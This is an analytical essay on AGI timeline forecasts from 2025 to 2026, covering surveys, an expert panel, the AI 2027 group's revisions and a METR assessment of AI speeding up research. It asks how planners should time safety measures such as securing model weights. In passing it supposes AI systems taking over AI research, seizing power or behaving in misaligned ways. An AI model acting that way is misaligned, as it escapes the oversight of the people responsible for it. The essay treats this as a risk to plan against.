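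The typical respondent gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. A lognormal curve through those two points has a log-spread of about 0.8, as in the running example, and gives roughly a one-third chance of arrival within five years. On that forecast, Ord's book would keep about two-thirds of its value, midway between his own figure and the one based on Greenblatt's forecast.

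Half of the respondents put their median between 2031 and 2036. This narrow range shows that their medians were close, but it is a poor measure of how unsure each person is. The range might also have been wider with different guests. One critic said the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of views, perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field. By contrast, among the 2,778 AI academics in the 2023 survey, the middle half of the medians for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

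The organisers asked respondents to divide effort between types of risk, not between dates, so the answers are only indirect evidence on whether the field neglects late arrival. Nearly three-quarters (43 of 59) wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. Respondents also favoured more work on improving the future that follows if humanity avoids catastrophe, an area that MacAskill and Taylor tentatively link to later dates. When asked to name up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, respondents most often chose advocacy, policy and US-China relations, while only 15% chose technical safety research.

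On average, respondents leaned slightly towards less work on preventing AI systems themselves from taking over. People with medians of 2032 or earlier wanted more of it, and people with later medians wanted substantially less. But the question didn't make clear whether the total budget was fixed, so some people who chose "less" may only have wanted to free up resources for something more neglected.

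## The case for letting a later expected date set the pace

The summit's respondents typically expected AGI in the early 2030s. Other well-informed people think it will more likely take decades, and they worry more about acting too quickly. If AGI arrives around 2050, a government that rushes through a law in 2027 may have to live with the law's flaws for more than twenty years before the law serves its main purpose.

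Some measures make sense only in an emergency. After Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast AGI by 2027, Lawfare warned that a three-year deadline could justify nearly anything. Governments might nationalise AI companies, restrict foreign researchers or ban some large models, and so stifle the research and collaboration that would solve the safety problems.

Hurried safety measures can also be designed for the wrong technology. Lawfare points out how different the field was in 2014, when generative adversarial networks, an early method of producing realistic images, were new. A safety rule designed for those networks would do little for today's language models. Waiting lets people design measures for the systems that exist by then, when more people will also be working on the problem.

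People who call for emergency action also risk losing credibility if AGI arrives late, and they may distract governments from problems that already exist. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that the idea of an unstoppable race to AGI gives governments an excuse to ignore the effects of current AI. But this is an objection to treating AGI as a race, not to expecting it soon. A government could expect AGI in 2028 and still regulate the AI that people use today.

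In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but left people in control. If they are right, AI's harms, such as inequality, will probably resemble those of earlier technologies, and drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things much worse. The essay describes what they consider the median outcome, and they haven't tried to put probabilities on the alternatives. Readers therefore have to estimate the chance of a more dangerous outcome themselves before they can decide whether a drastic measure is justified.

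### A panel with a median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides some of the strongest evidence for a late date. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

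Panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, so their dates include any delay in recognising it. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

These dates leave out the one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it lowers the experts' chance of AGI by 2039 from 25% to about 20%, and by 2050 from 50% to about 40%. The date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving moves to the late 2050s. (These figures are approximate, because they combine the median answers to two separate questions.)

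The early years matter more for anyone who wants to slow down. A lognormal curve through the experts' 25th percentile and median has a log-spread of about 0.9. After allowing for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the curve gives roughly a 3% chance of AGI within five years and 13% within ten.

A late median can come with a larger chance of early arrival than the panel's. In the 2023 survey of AI academics by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. That was 24 years away, the same distance as the panel's median of 2050. But the academics also gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2027, about four years after the survey. The panel's curve gives about 2% for its first four years, even though its milestone is easier because it leaves out physical work.

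The panel also expects AI to matter a great deal before AGI arrives. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI will be as important as a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and a further 11% chance that it will rank with the rise of humans. These total 35%, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Both figures are well above the panel's chance of AGI by then, so its late AGI dates don't justify putting off every precaution against AI.

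Some evidence also suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of progress. When the survey opened, METR estimated that AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern across 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader would have done well to assume that anything the company leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as predicted.

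These results concern short-term progress, and someone who was wrong about 2026 could still be right that the last steps to AGI will take decades. But some experts have moved to much earlier dates since the panel answered. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, with AI already speeding up research.

### How much better the later measure has to be

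Suppose a government can pass a hurried law now or spend w years designing a better one. To keep the example simple, assume that the law does good only once AGI arrives, and that it is worthless if it comes too late. Waiting is the better choice if

value of the later law / value of the hurried law > 1 / (1 − F(w))

where F(w) is the chance that AGI arrives during the wait.

| Forecast | How much better the law must be after two years | After five years |
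|---|---|---|
| Running example, median of four years | 24% | 156% |
| Corrected with an uncertain overrun ratio, median of six years | 18% | 76% |
| Every duration multiplied by 1.5, median of six years | 9% | 69% |
| The panel's experts | Less than 1% | 3% |

Someone who shares the experts' forecast should wait five years for almost any improvement in the law, but someone who has corrected their median from four years to six should wait that long only if the law would become at least 69% better. The correction makes a two-year wait easier to justify, but waiting for most improvements would make sense only to someone who believes that AGI is probably decades away and very unlikely to arrive early.

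The example also assumes that the government can't pass a simple law now and replace it later. If it can, waiting avoids only the trouble of legislating twice and any harm the first law does in the meantime. A rule that companies must report serious accidents is fairly easy to amend. It would be much harder to win back foreign researchers who had left, or to restore the reputation of experts who had raised a false alarm, so the case for waiting is strongest for measures that risk those outcomes.

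### Saving money for later

Unlike most resources, money can grow while its owner waits. Dickens's 2021 forum post *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a simple model of how quickly donors should spend their money.

In the model, all donors act together and start with a fixed sum. Once a decade, they decide how much to spend on safety research and invest the rest. Nobody knows how much research is enough. If the donors have paid for too little when AGI arrives, everyone dies; otherwise, they receive a benefit equal to the logarithm of their remaining money. Spending sooner makes the research more likely to be ready in time, while spending later lets the investments grow and pay for more research in total.

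If the median date for AGI is ten years away, the best plan is for the donors to spend about 5% of their money a year for the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI still hasn't arrived. If the median is around 2050, about thirty years away at the time, spending should peak at 3% a year. If the median is 100 years away, the donors should spend nothing for the first fifty years and about 1% a year after that.

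Dickens reports these results by median, but the best plan depends on the whole distribution. The model uses a lognormal arrival date, with the median and spread as separate inputs. Donors should hold back all their money only if AGI is very unlikely to arrive in the current decade. If the spread stays the same, a longer median lowers the chance of arrival this decade because it multiplies every possible waiting time by the same factor.

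With a log-spread of 0.8, for example, a median of 100 years gives only a 0.2% chance of AGI in the first decade. But Dickens also describes a much wider forecast, with a 50% chance of AGI within 30 years and a 95% chance within 300. A forecast that wide with a median of 100 years would give a 5% chance in the first decade and 31% in the first fifty years, which would make spending nothing for fifty years much harder to defend.

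Under the model, a planner who moves their median from four years to six has little reason to slow down. Even when the median roughly triples, from ten years to about thirty, the highest spending rate falls only from 5% to 3%. Four and six years are also both within the first decade, when the donors make only one decision.

Dickens calls it a toy model, and some of its assumptions favour waiting. It assumes that money turns into research instantly, but real donors need years to build research groups, so they would have to start sooner. The best plan also depends on how much the donors value leftover money. In an earlier draft, where they cared only about avoiding extinction, the best plan was to spend a much larger share each decade, in some cases everything they had left.

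In the comments, Dickens applied the model to people instead of money. He supposed that the field had 1% of the workers it needed, that recruiting brought a 20% return, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. The best plan under these assumptions was to only recruit until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. This plan leaves an even chance that AGI arrives before any research has started. It could still be the best plan if a field that small had almost no chance of finishing in time, but it is a poor guide for a field that can already do useful work.

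### When the technology comes soon and its effects come late

The panel's late dates are for the technology itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but its effects on society to take longer, because people and organisations change slowly.

They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had separated the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the decision to adopt them. Each has its own speed limit, and together these limits put the largest economic and social effects decades away.

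Planners who accept this view still have a reason to start now, because Kapoor and colleagues call for serious reform of institutions, which is slow work. In the medical example, they ask whether drug testing could become faster without losing its purpose. They also call for resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Making AI systems do what their developers intend is only one of the defences they want.

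They also disagree with people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed and try to protect them from AI. In their view, slowing change can gain valuable time but shouldn't become a goal in itself. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

Slow adoption delays some dangers more than others. Mass unemployment can't happen until many employers have adopted AI. But a cyberattack needs only one attacker with a capable model, and Kapoor and colleagues expect such models to remain widely available. Automating AI research requires changes at only a few companies, which are already keen to use AI.

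Greenblatt's forecast is about that last case, so slow change in hospitals is weak evidence against it. Kapoor and colleagues offer more relevant evidence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues still take the possibility of automated research seriously, and they plan to repeat the tests with better models to get early warning if agents start to succeed.

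### What officials concluded from GPT-5

Officials have also treated early AGI as unlikely. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. That weekend, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto said that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025).

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced the whole statement. Sacks argued that the leading models had similar abilities and kept overtaking one another, which shouldn't happen if one company's AI were rapidly improving itself and leaving the others behind. He said predictions of mass job loss were as overhyped as AGI. He added that the situation could change.

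Most of this concerns how AGI would arrive rather than when. For example, five companies could stay level and all reach AGI within three years. Sacks welcomed the competition because it spread power and helped the United States. He didn't propose dropping any particular safety measure.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further. After GPT-5 came out, he wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and that events had effectively proved it wrong. According to Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026), he worked on a national framework for regulating AI before announcing that he would leave at the end of June 2026. Calling the idea harmful comes close to saying that the government should do less about it, but neither adviser tied a specific decision to a later forecast.

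Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* predicted at the time that policymakers would see preparation as less urgent. It said this would be a mistake because GPT-5 wasn't much larger than its predecessors, so its modest improvement didn't show what larger models could do. GPT-5's result on METR's measure also fitted the existing exponential trend.

Greenblatt also lowered his forecast after GPT-5, but he still gave a 15% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029, so he had not ruled out early arrival.

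### How "long" timelines became short

The argument for responding to a long timeline by doing nothing used to be stronger. In a 2025 essay, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought extremely advanced AI might arrive within ten or twenty years. They wanted to start preparing at once because the preparations could take decades. Their opponents saw no evidence that such AI would arrive within about thirty years and wanted to work on existing problems such as bias and surveillance. Toner thinks both positions were sensible given what each side believed.

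The forecasting panel's experts have late timelines by current standards, but their forecast would have counted as bold ten years ago. The curve fitted to their answers gives about a 13% chance that advanced AI arrives by 2036. In 2016, one writer used 8,500 words to defend the claim that this chance was more than 10%.

*"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (Toner, 2025) puts the current range of views at roughly three to twenty years and concludes that even people at the late end should support preparation now. A commenter on a forum copy of the essay replied that this range reflects views in technology circles. The commenter said that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The commenter thought the physicists might not know the latest AI, but that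 people in technology might also underestimate how hard physics is.

The panel's median of 2050 also lies a few years outside Toner's range. But the panel still gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so a safeguard that takes thirteen years to build would have about that chance of coming too late if work on it started in 2026.

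## How one group's forecasts moved later and then earlier, 2025 to 2026

Between April 2025 and January 2026, two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* moved their AGI medians later by two to four years. By November 2026 they had moved their forecasts earlier, and thought that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027. They published figures at each step, often including how much extra time they had allowed for unknown problems, so their record shows how such allowances affect a real forecast.

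### Later dates, up to January 2026

The medians in the table come from the AI Futures Project, which usually treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year. Its longest record of forecasts is for AGI, by which it means Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
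| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Before 2025, nearly every change was to an earlier date. Kokotajlo's median had been about 2070 in 2018, and Lifland's moved almost thirty years earlier between 2021 and April 2025. Lifland had at first leaned towards later dates than others in AI safety, because people who go into the field tend to be those who expect AGI soon. In July 2022 Lifland's median moved ten years earlier, after AI did far better than expected on two tests, one of competition mathematics and one of general knowledge.

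In 2025 the group's forecasts moved later. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work. Lifland moved to 2033 in July, after correcting the group's computer model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and then to 2035 in November, after the first results from a new model.

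In January 2026, Lifland adjusted the model's forecasts for two milestones in opposite directions. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, largely to allow for unknown mistakes. Lifland's median for AGI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy, which should speed up the later progress toward AGI. These adjustments reduced the gap between the two milestones from about five and a half years to about two and a half. A planner who also added a year and a half to the model's AGI date for unknown mistakes would get a date three years later than Lifland's.

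### How newspapers overstated the delay

The newspapers that reported a delay in early 2026 measured it from 2027, the scenario's year and the group's mode, or most likely year. Kokotajlo's new median was December 2030, almost three and a half years after the middle of 2027. But his old median was 2028, so his median had moved by only about two and a half years. The remaining year was the gap between the old mode and the old median, which already existed when the scenario came out. The mode had moved by only one year, from 2027 to 2028.

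The papers that used the new model's output also attributed Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo, whose own AGI median was four years earlier. The group has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

The *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* also implied that the group had been confident about 2027. By then, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 was only the most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The mistake is understandable, since the scenario has the year in its title. Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that moving the scenario to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The AI Futures Project concedes that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

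### Earlier dates from April 2026

The forecasts first moved earlier again in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier.

The model's main input at the time was METR's measure of the length of software tasks AI can complete. Kokotajlo had estimated that this length doubled every five and a half months, but now estimated that it doubled every four. If the doubling time is constant, this change shortens the wait for any given task length by 27%, a schedule correction with a multiplier of 0.73.

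After seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he also lowered the requirement for an Automated Coder, from succeeding 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years to doing so on tasks that take one year. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the lower requirement moves his forecast earlier by about another six months.

The group had also been comparing events with its own scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they could measure were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after the scenario was published. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, which is the range they report. By July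 they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and the same calculation gives August 2027 to December 2028.

This fixed multiplier is based on the assumption that everything keeps the same pace, but in August 2026 AI's speed-up of software research was much further behind the scenario than the other measures. Within three months, new evidence suggested that the speed-up was ahead of the scenario.

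### Three forecasts in August 2026

The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives three people's forecast dates for the Automated Coder. The table's last column comes from a lognormal curve fitted to each person's first two dates.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Chance by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | About 54% |
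| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | About 34% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | About 20% |

Halstead's median is fourteen months later than Kokotajlo's, yet both reach a 10% chance in the same month. Someone who needed to be ready by the 10th percentile could have used either forecast. But their probabilities of arrival by the end of 2027 differ by 20 percentage points.

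The group's preferred method extrapolated "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. If the present uplift is u, the amount above 1 doubles every D months, and the Automated Coder needs an uplift of A, the wait is

D × log₂( (A − 1) / (u − 1) )

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which ends in May 2028.

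The present uplift was the hardest input to measure. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in April, while a METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The wait falls to 13 months with an uplift of 4 and rises to 33 months with an uplift of 1.2.

Two other methods, based on task length and on AI companies' revenue, gave Kokotajlo almost the same date as the full version of the uplift method. He took this as a reason to be slightly more confident than the model. The agreement was weaker support than it looked, because he had chosen the inputs to all three methods himself and all three fed into the same model of how AI progress speeds up. In December 2025, by contrast, he had responded to uncertain evidence by widening his forecast in both directions.

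### What Halstead's allowance did

Halstead thought the model was too confident that the Automated Coder would arrive soon, partly because of what he called unknown unknowns. He also suspected that poor judgement or misaligned behaviour by AI systems might become the obstacle. The table shows the change he made. (The model's figure for January 2035 was "nearly 90%", so its last two entries are approximate.)

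| | By January 2030 | Between January 2030 and January 2035 | Later, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Halstead | 60% | 20% | 20% |

He lowered the chance that the Automated Coder will have arrived by ten percentage points at both dates. For January 2030, this cuts the chance of arrival by a seventh, from 70% to 60%, and raises the chance that it hasn't arrived from 30% to 40%. For January 2035, it doubles the chance that it hasn't arrived, from 10% to 20%. The chance of arrival between the two dates stays at 20%, so he in effect moved ten points from before January 2030 to after January 2035.

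We can't tell from his two figures which of the years before 2030 lost the ten points. He may have given a weight of roughly one in seven to a slow world in which the Automated Coder takes much longer, which would cut the probability of every earlier period by about a seventh. Or he may have stretched and widened the whole curve. A lognormal curve fitted to the model's two figures gives a 31% chance of arrival within a year. Adding the slow world would lower that to about 26%, while a lognormal curve fitted to his own figures gives 29%.

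In both versions, the median is around December 2028, about six months later than the model's median and close to the January 2029 median he published. The allowance that caused this six-month shift lowered the chance of arrival within one year by between two and five percentage points.

Halstead adjusted the model's estimates of how long the step from the Automated Coder to AGI would take. In a quarter of the simulated futures, he set a minimum of six months, because real research may have sequential stages that the model leaves out. This cuts the chance that the step takes less than six months by a quarter. He also set a maximum, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, because the model ignored the automation of hardware research, which could shorten the step. This halves the chance that the step takes more than five years.

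### The surprise in November

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The assessment measured progress with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since, which is 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

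METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The part of the speed-up due to AI is then

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also estimates that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The *AI 2027* scenario doesn't reach this pace until five months later.

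How surprising this should be depends on the analysis. Lorica notes that the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the calculation includes other companies' models. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution is about 1.3 times for the 1.4 figure and between 1.08 and 2.5 times for the full range.

The index also consists mostly of tasks with clear answers. An Associated Press article published by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), described Anthropic as developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. That claim is broader than what METR measured.

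Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast five days after the assessment. They all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given only an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In January, he had given at most a 27% chance of AGI by the end of 2028.

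They reached the new dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which experiments are worth running) gave July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. None of these extrapolations assumed that progress would speed up further.

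The group also went back to its model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This is the most alarming result and probably the least reliable, since it comes from the few runs that fitted the evidence, in a model that had just made a bad prediction. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates became later. The group tried to find out what was wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

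All these forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group had been unclear about this before, but in August it decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as was technically feasible. A forecast of what will actually happen also has to account for the chance of a slowdown. For example, if the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it into 2028, the overall chance of one in 2027 is 45%.

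### Whether the early side had been too thin

Something with a chance of less than 4% should still happen now and then, and a group that forecasts many quantities will be badly wrong about a few of them. But the surprise is some evidence against the model. Suppose a reader thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance that the model badly underrated fast acceleration, in which case the true chance of 1.7 times was 20% instead of 4%. On learning that it had happened, the reader should raise the 20% to

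(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.04) = 56%

If METR's estimate is too high, the reader should raise it by less.

The 4% was the model's output before anyone had added time for unknown problems, so allowances for delay didn't cause this surprise. The model's range was too narrow on the fast side, and a forecaster who corrected only for lateness would not have fixed this.

The group's forecasts also allowed for early arrival. In August its members gave the Automated Coder between a 20% and a 54% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland's forecast changed the most. The Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, so on the August forecast Lifland could have given it at most about a 20% chance by the end of 2027. In November Lifland thought it more likely than not to arrive by then.

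One of Lifland's earlier allowances may also have been in the wrong direction. In April 2025, Lifland chose 2030 for the superhuman coder, a milestone slightly harder than the Automated Coder, instead of the model's December 2028. This made the forecast wait about 1.4 times as long. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by the end of 2027, AI will presumably have reached the superhuman coder milestone by then too. The actual wait would then be at most three-quarters of the model's forecast and about half of Lifland's, an overrun ratio well below one.

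Other forecasters made the same kind of mistake, as Todd found in October when scoring 18 months of forecasts:

- In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They had $100 billion by July.
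- In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last or fall back to the older, slower trend. Todd often forecast something halfway between the two, which was too slow because the faster trend continued. A forecast that gave real weight to each trend would have had the same midpoint but put much more probability on early dates.

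These results don't mean that every AI forecast should move earlier. Most forecasters, Todd included, expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right. Todd's own revenue forecast for the end of 2026 may prove too high. *AI 2027* was slightly too fast on most of the quantities its authors could check, and Todd still counts it among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Benchmark scores and revenue are also only rough guides to when AI can do a researcher's whole job.

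### Doubts about the new forecast

Outsiders can't check the most important part of METR's argument, which is how much of the speedup in progress was due to AI. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The published index does support the claim that progress sped up.

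*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculated how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work for the claim in its title to be true. Progress comes from better methods as well as more training compute, so doubling the overall pace without extra compute requires methods to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, or four to nine times. The easiest ideas also run out sooner, so the required speedup in labour might by now be about ten times. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speedup of twelve times.

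Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such numbers hard to believe. In a model by Greenblatt, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep their best AI. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, enough to make overall progress 10–12% faster. That is far below seven or ten times, though it probably understates AI's full contribution, because the researchers were comparing their best AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with having no AI.

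Part of the difference could come from computing power. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but according to Tadepalli it didn't rule out the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. If experiment compute were twice its usual level, Greenblatt's model would predict progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

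Tadepalli's other main objection is to the last step, from automated AI research to AGI. METR studied AI research, and people with long timelines mostly doubt that automating it would quickly lead to AI that beats experts at everything else, since other fields may need data that is slow to collect. METR's report gives someone who held that view in October no reason to drop it. They could accept the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and still reject the 35–65% for AGI.

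In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

Events in 2027 will be weak evidence of how good these forecasters are. If AGI arrives before 2028, that would favour the author who gave it 65% over the one who gave it 35%, but by less than two to one. If governments or AI companies slow development substantially, the forecast's condition will not be met and nobody will be able to score it. This is also the record of one small group whose members influence one another, so it can't show how often forecasts in general move earlier again after moving later.

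Even so, the speed of the reversal matters to anyone who plans by the latest median. A safeguard that needs eighteen months of work would be ready in July 2027 if a planner began it in January 2026. If the planner instead postponed the work by two and a half years because Kokotajlo's median had moved that much later, it would be due to start in mid-2028. If the planner then changed course after the November forecast and started at once, the safeguard would be ready in May 2028, several months after the group expects AI to have taken over AI research.

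## Safety and policy decisions sorted by what they depend on

The planner who postponed the eighteen-month safeguard was wrong to schedule urgent work around the median, though the median is the right number for someone deciding whether to start a doctorate. A planner can find out which number matters by working through the decision in three versions of the running example and seeing where the answer changes.

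| Version of the forecast | Chance within two years | Median | Precaution costing 12% of the loss it averts | Five-year project worth twice as much as a one-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 4 years | Take it | Choose the one-year project |
| Pace halves after two years | 19% | 6 years | Take it | Choose the five-year project |
| Every duration multiplied by 1.5 | 8% | 6 years | Skip it | Choose the five-year project |

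A decision depends on the median if it changes between the first two versions, which agree about the next two years but have different medians. It depends on the chance of early arrival if it changes between the last two, which share a median but differ on that chance. If the decision is the same in all three, correcting the forecast doesn't affect it.

The next table sorts real measures in this way. Most of the lead times are rough judgements.

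| Measure | Lead time | Cost of being ready too early | Cost of being ready too late | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | One to several years | Security staff, slower research | Someone steals the model | Early risk |
| Emergency plans | Weeks or months | Regular updates | Officials improvise | Early risk |
| Testing before release | Months to design, weeks per model | Later products | People are already using a dangerous model | Early risk |
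| Ability to pause | Short within one country, years between countries | Staff and diplomatic effort | Nobody can stop a dangerous project | Early risk |
| Detailed plans using present techniques | Weeks or months | The plan goes out of date | Companies have no plan to follow | Early risk |
| Doctorate | About five years | Little, since most skills last | The student's lost years of other work | Median |
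| New research field | About ten years | Some results go out of date | Unfinished research | Median and later dates |
| Student outreach | Two to ten years | Little | The students are still in training | Median and later dates |
| Support for junior politicians | Ten years or more | Little | The politicians don't yet hold powerful posts | Later dates |
| AI safety work in China | Five to ten years or more | Little | The community is too small to have influence | Later dates |
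| Commitment triggered by a test | None for the trigger, but the safeguard behind it has one | An unnecessary wait | A model passes the test before the safeguard exists | Capability, with early risk for the preparation |

Most of this sorting depends on how much is lost by being late. A student who finishes a doctorate too late has lost some years of other work, but a company that secures its model only after it has been stolen can't undo the theft, and may lose far more than it spent on security.

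### Safeguards that have to be ready early

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier and warned that if a company trained a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and might be able to steal the weights too. That milestone comes before AGI, so the deadline for security is earlier than the forecast date for AGI.

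An eighteen-month security programme that started in December 2026 would probably finish too late if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027. A company that takes their forecast seriously should start with the measures it can finish within months and consider delaying training until the rest are ready.

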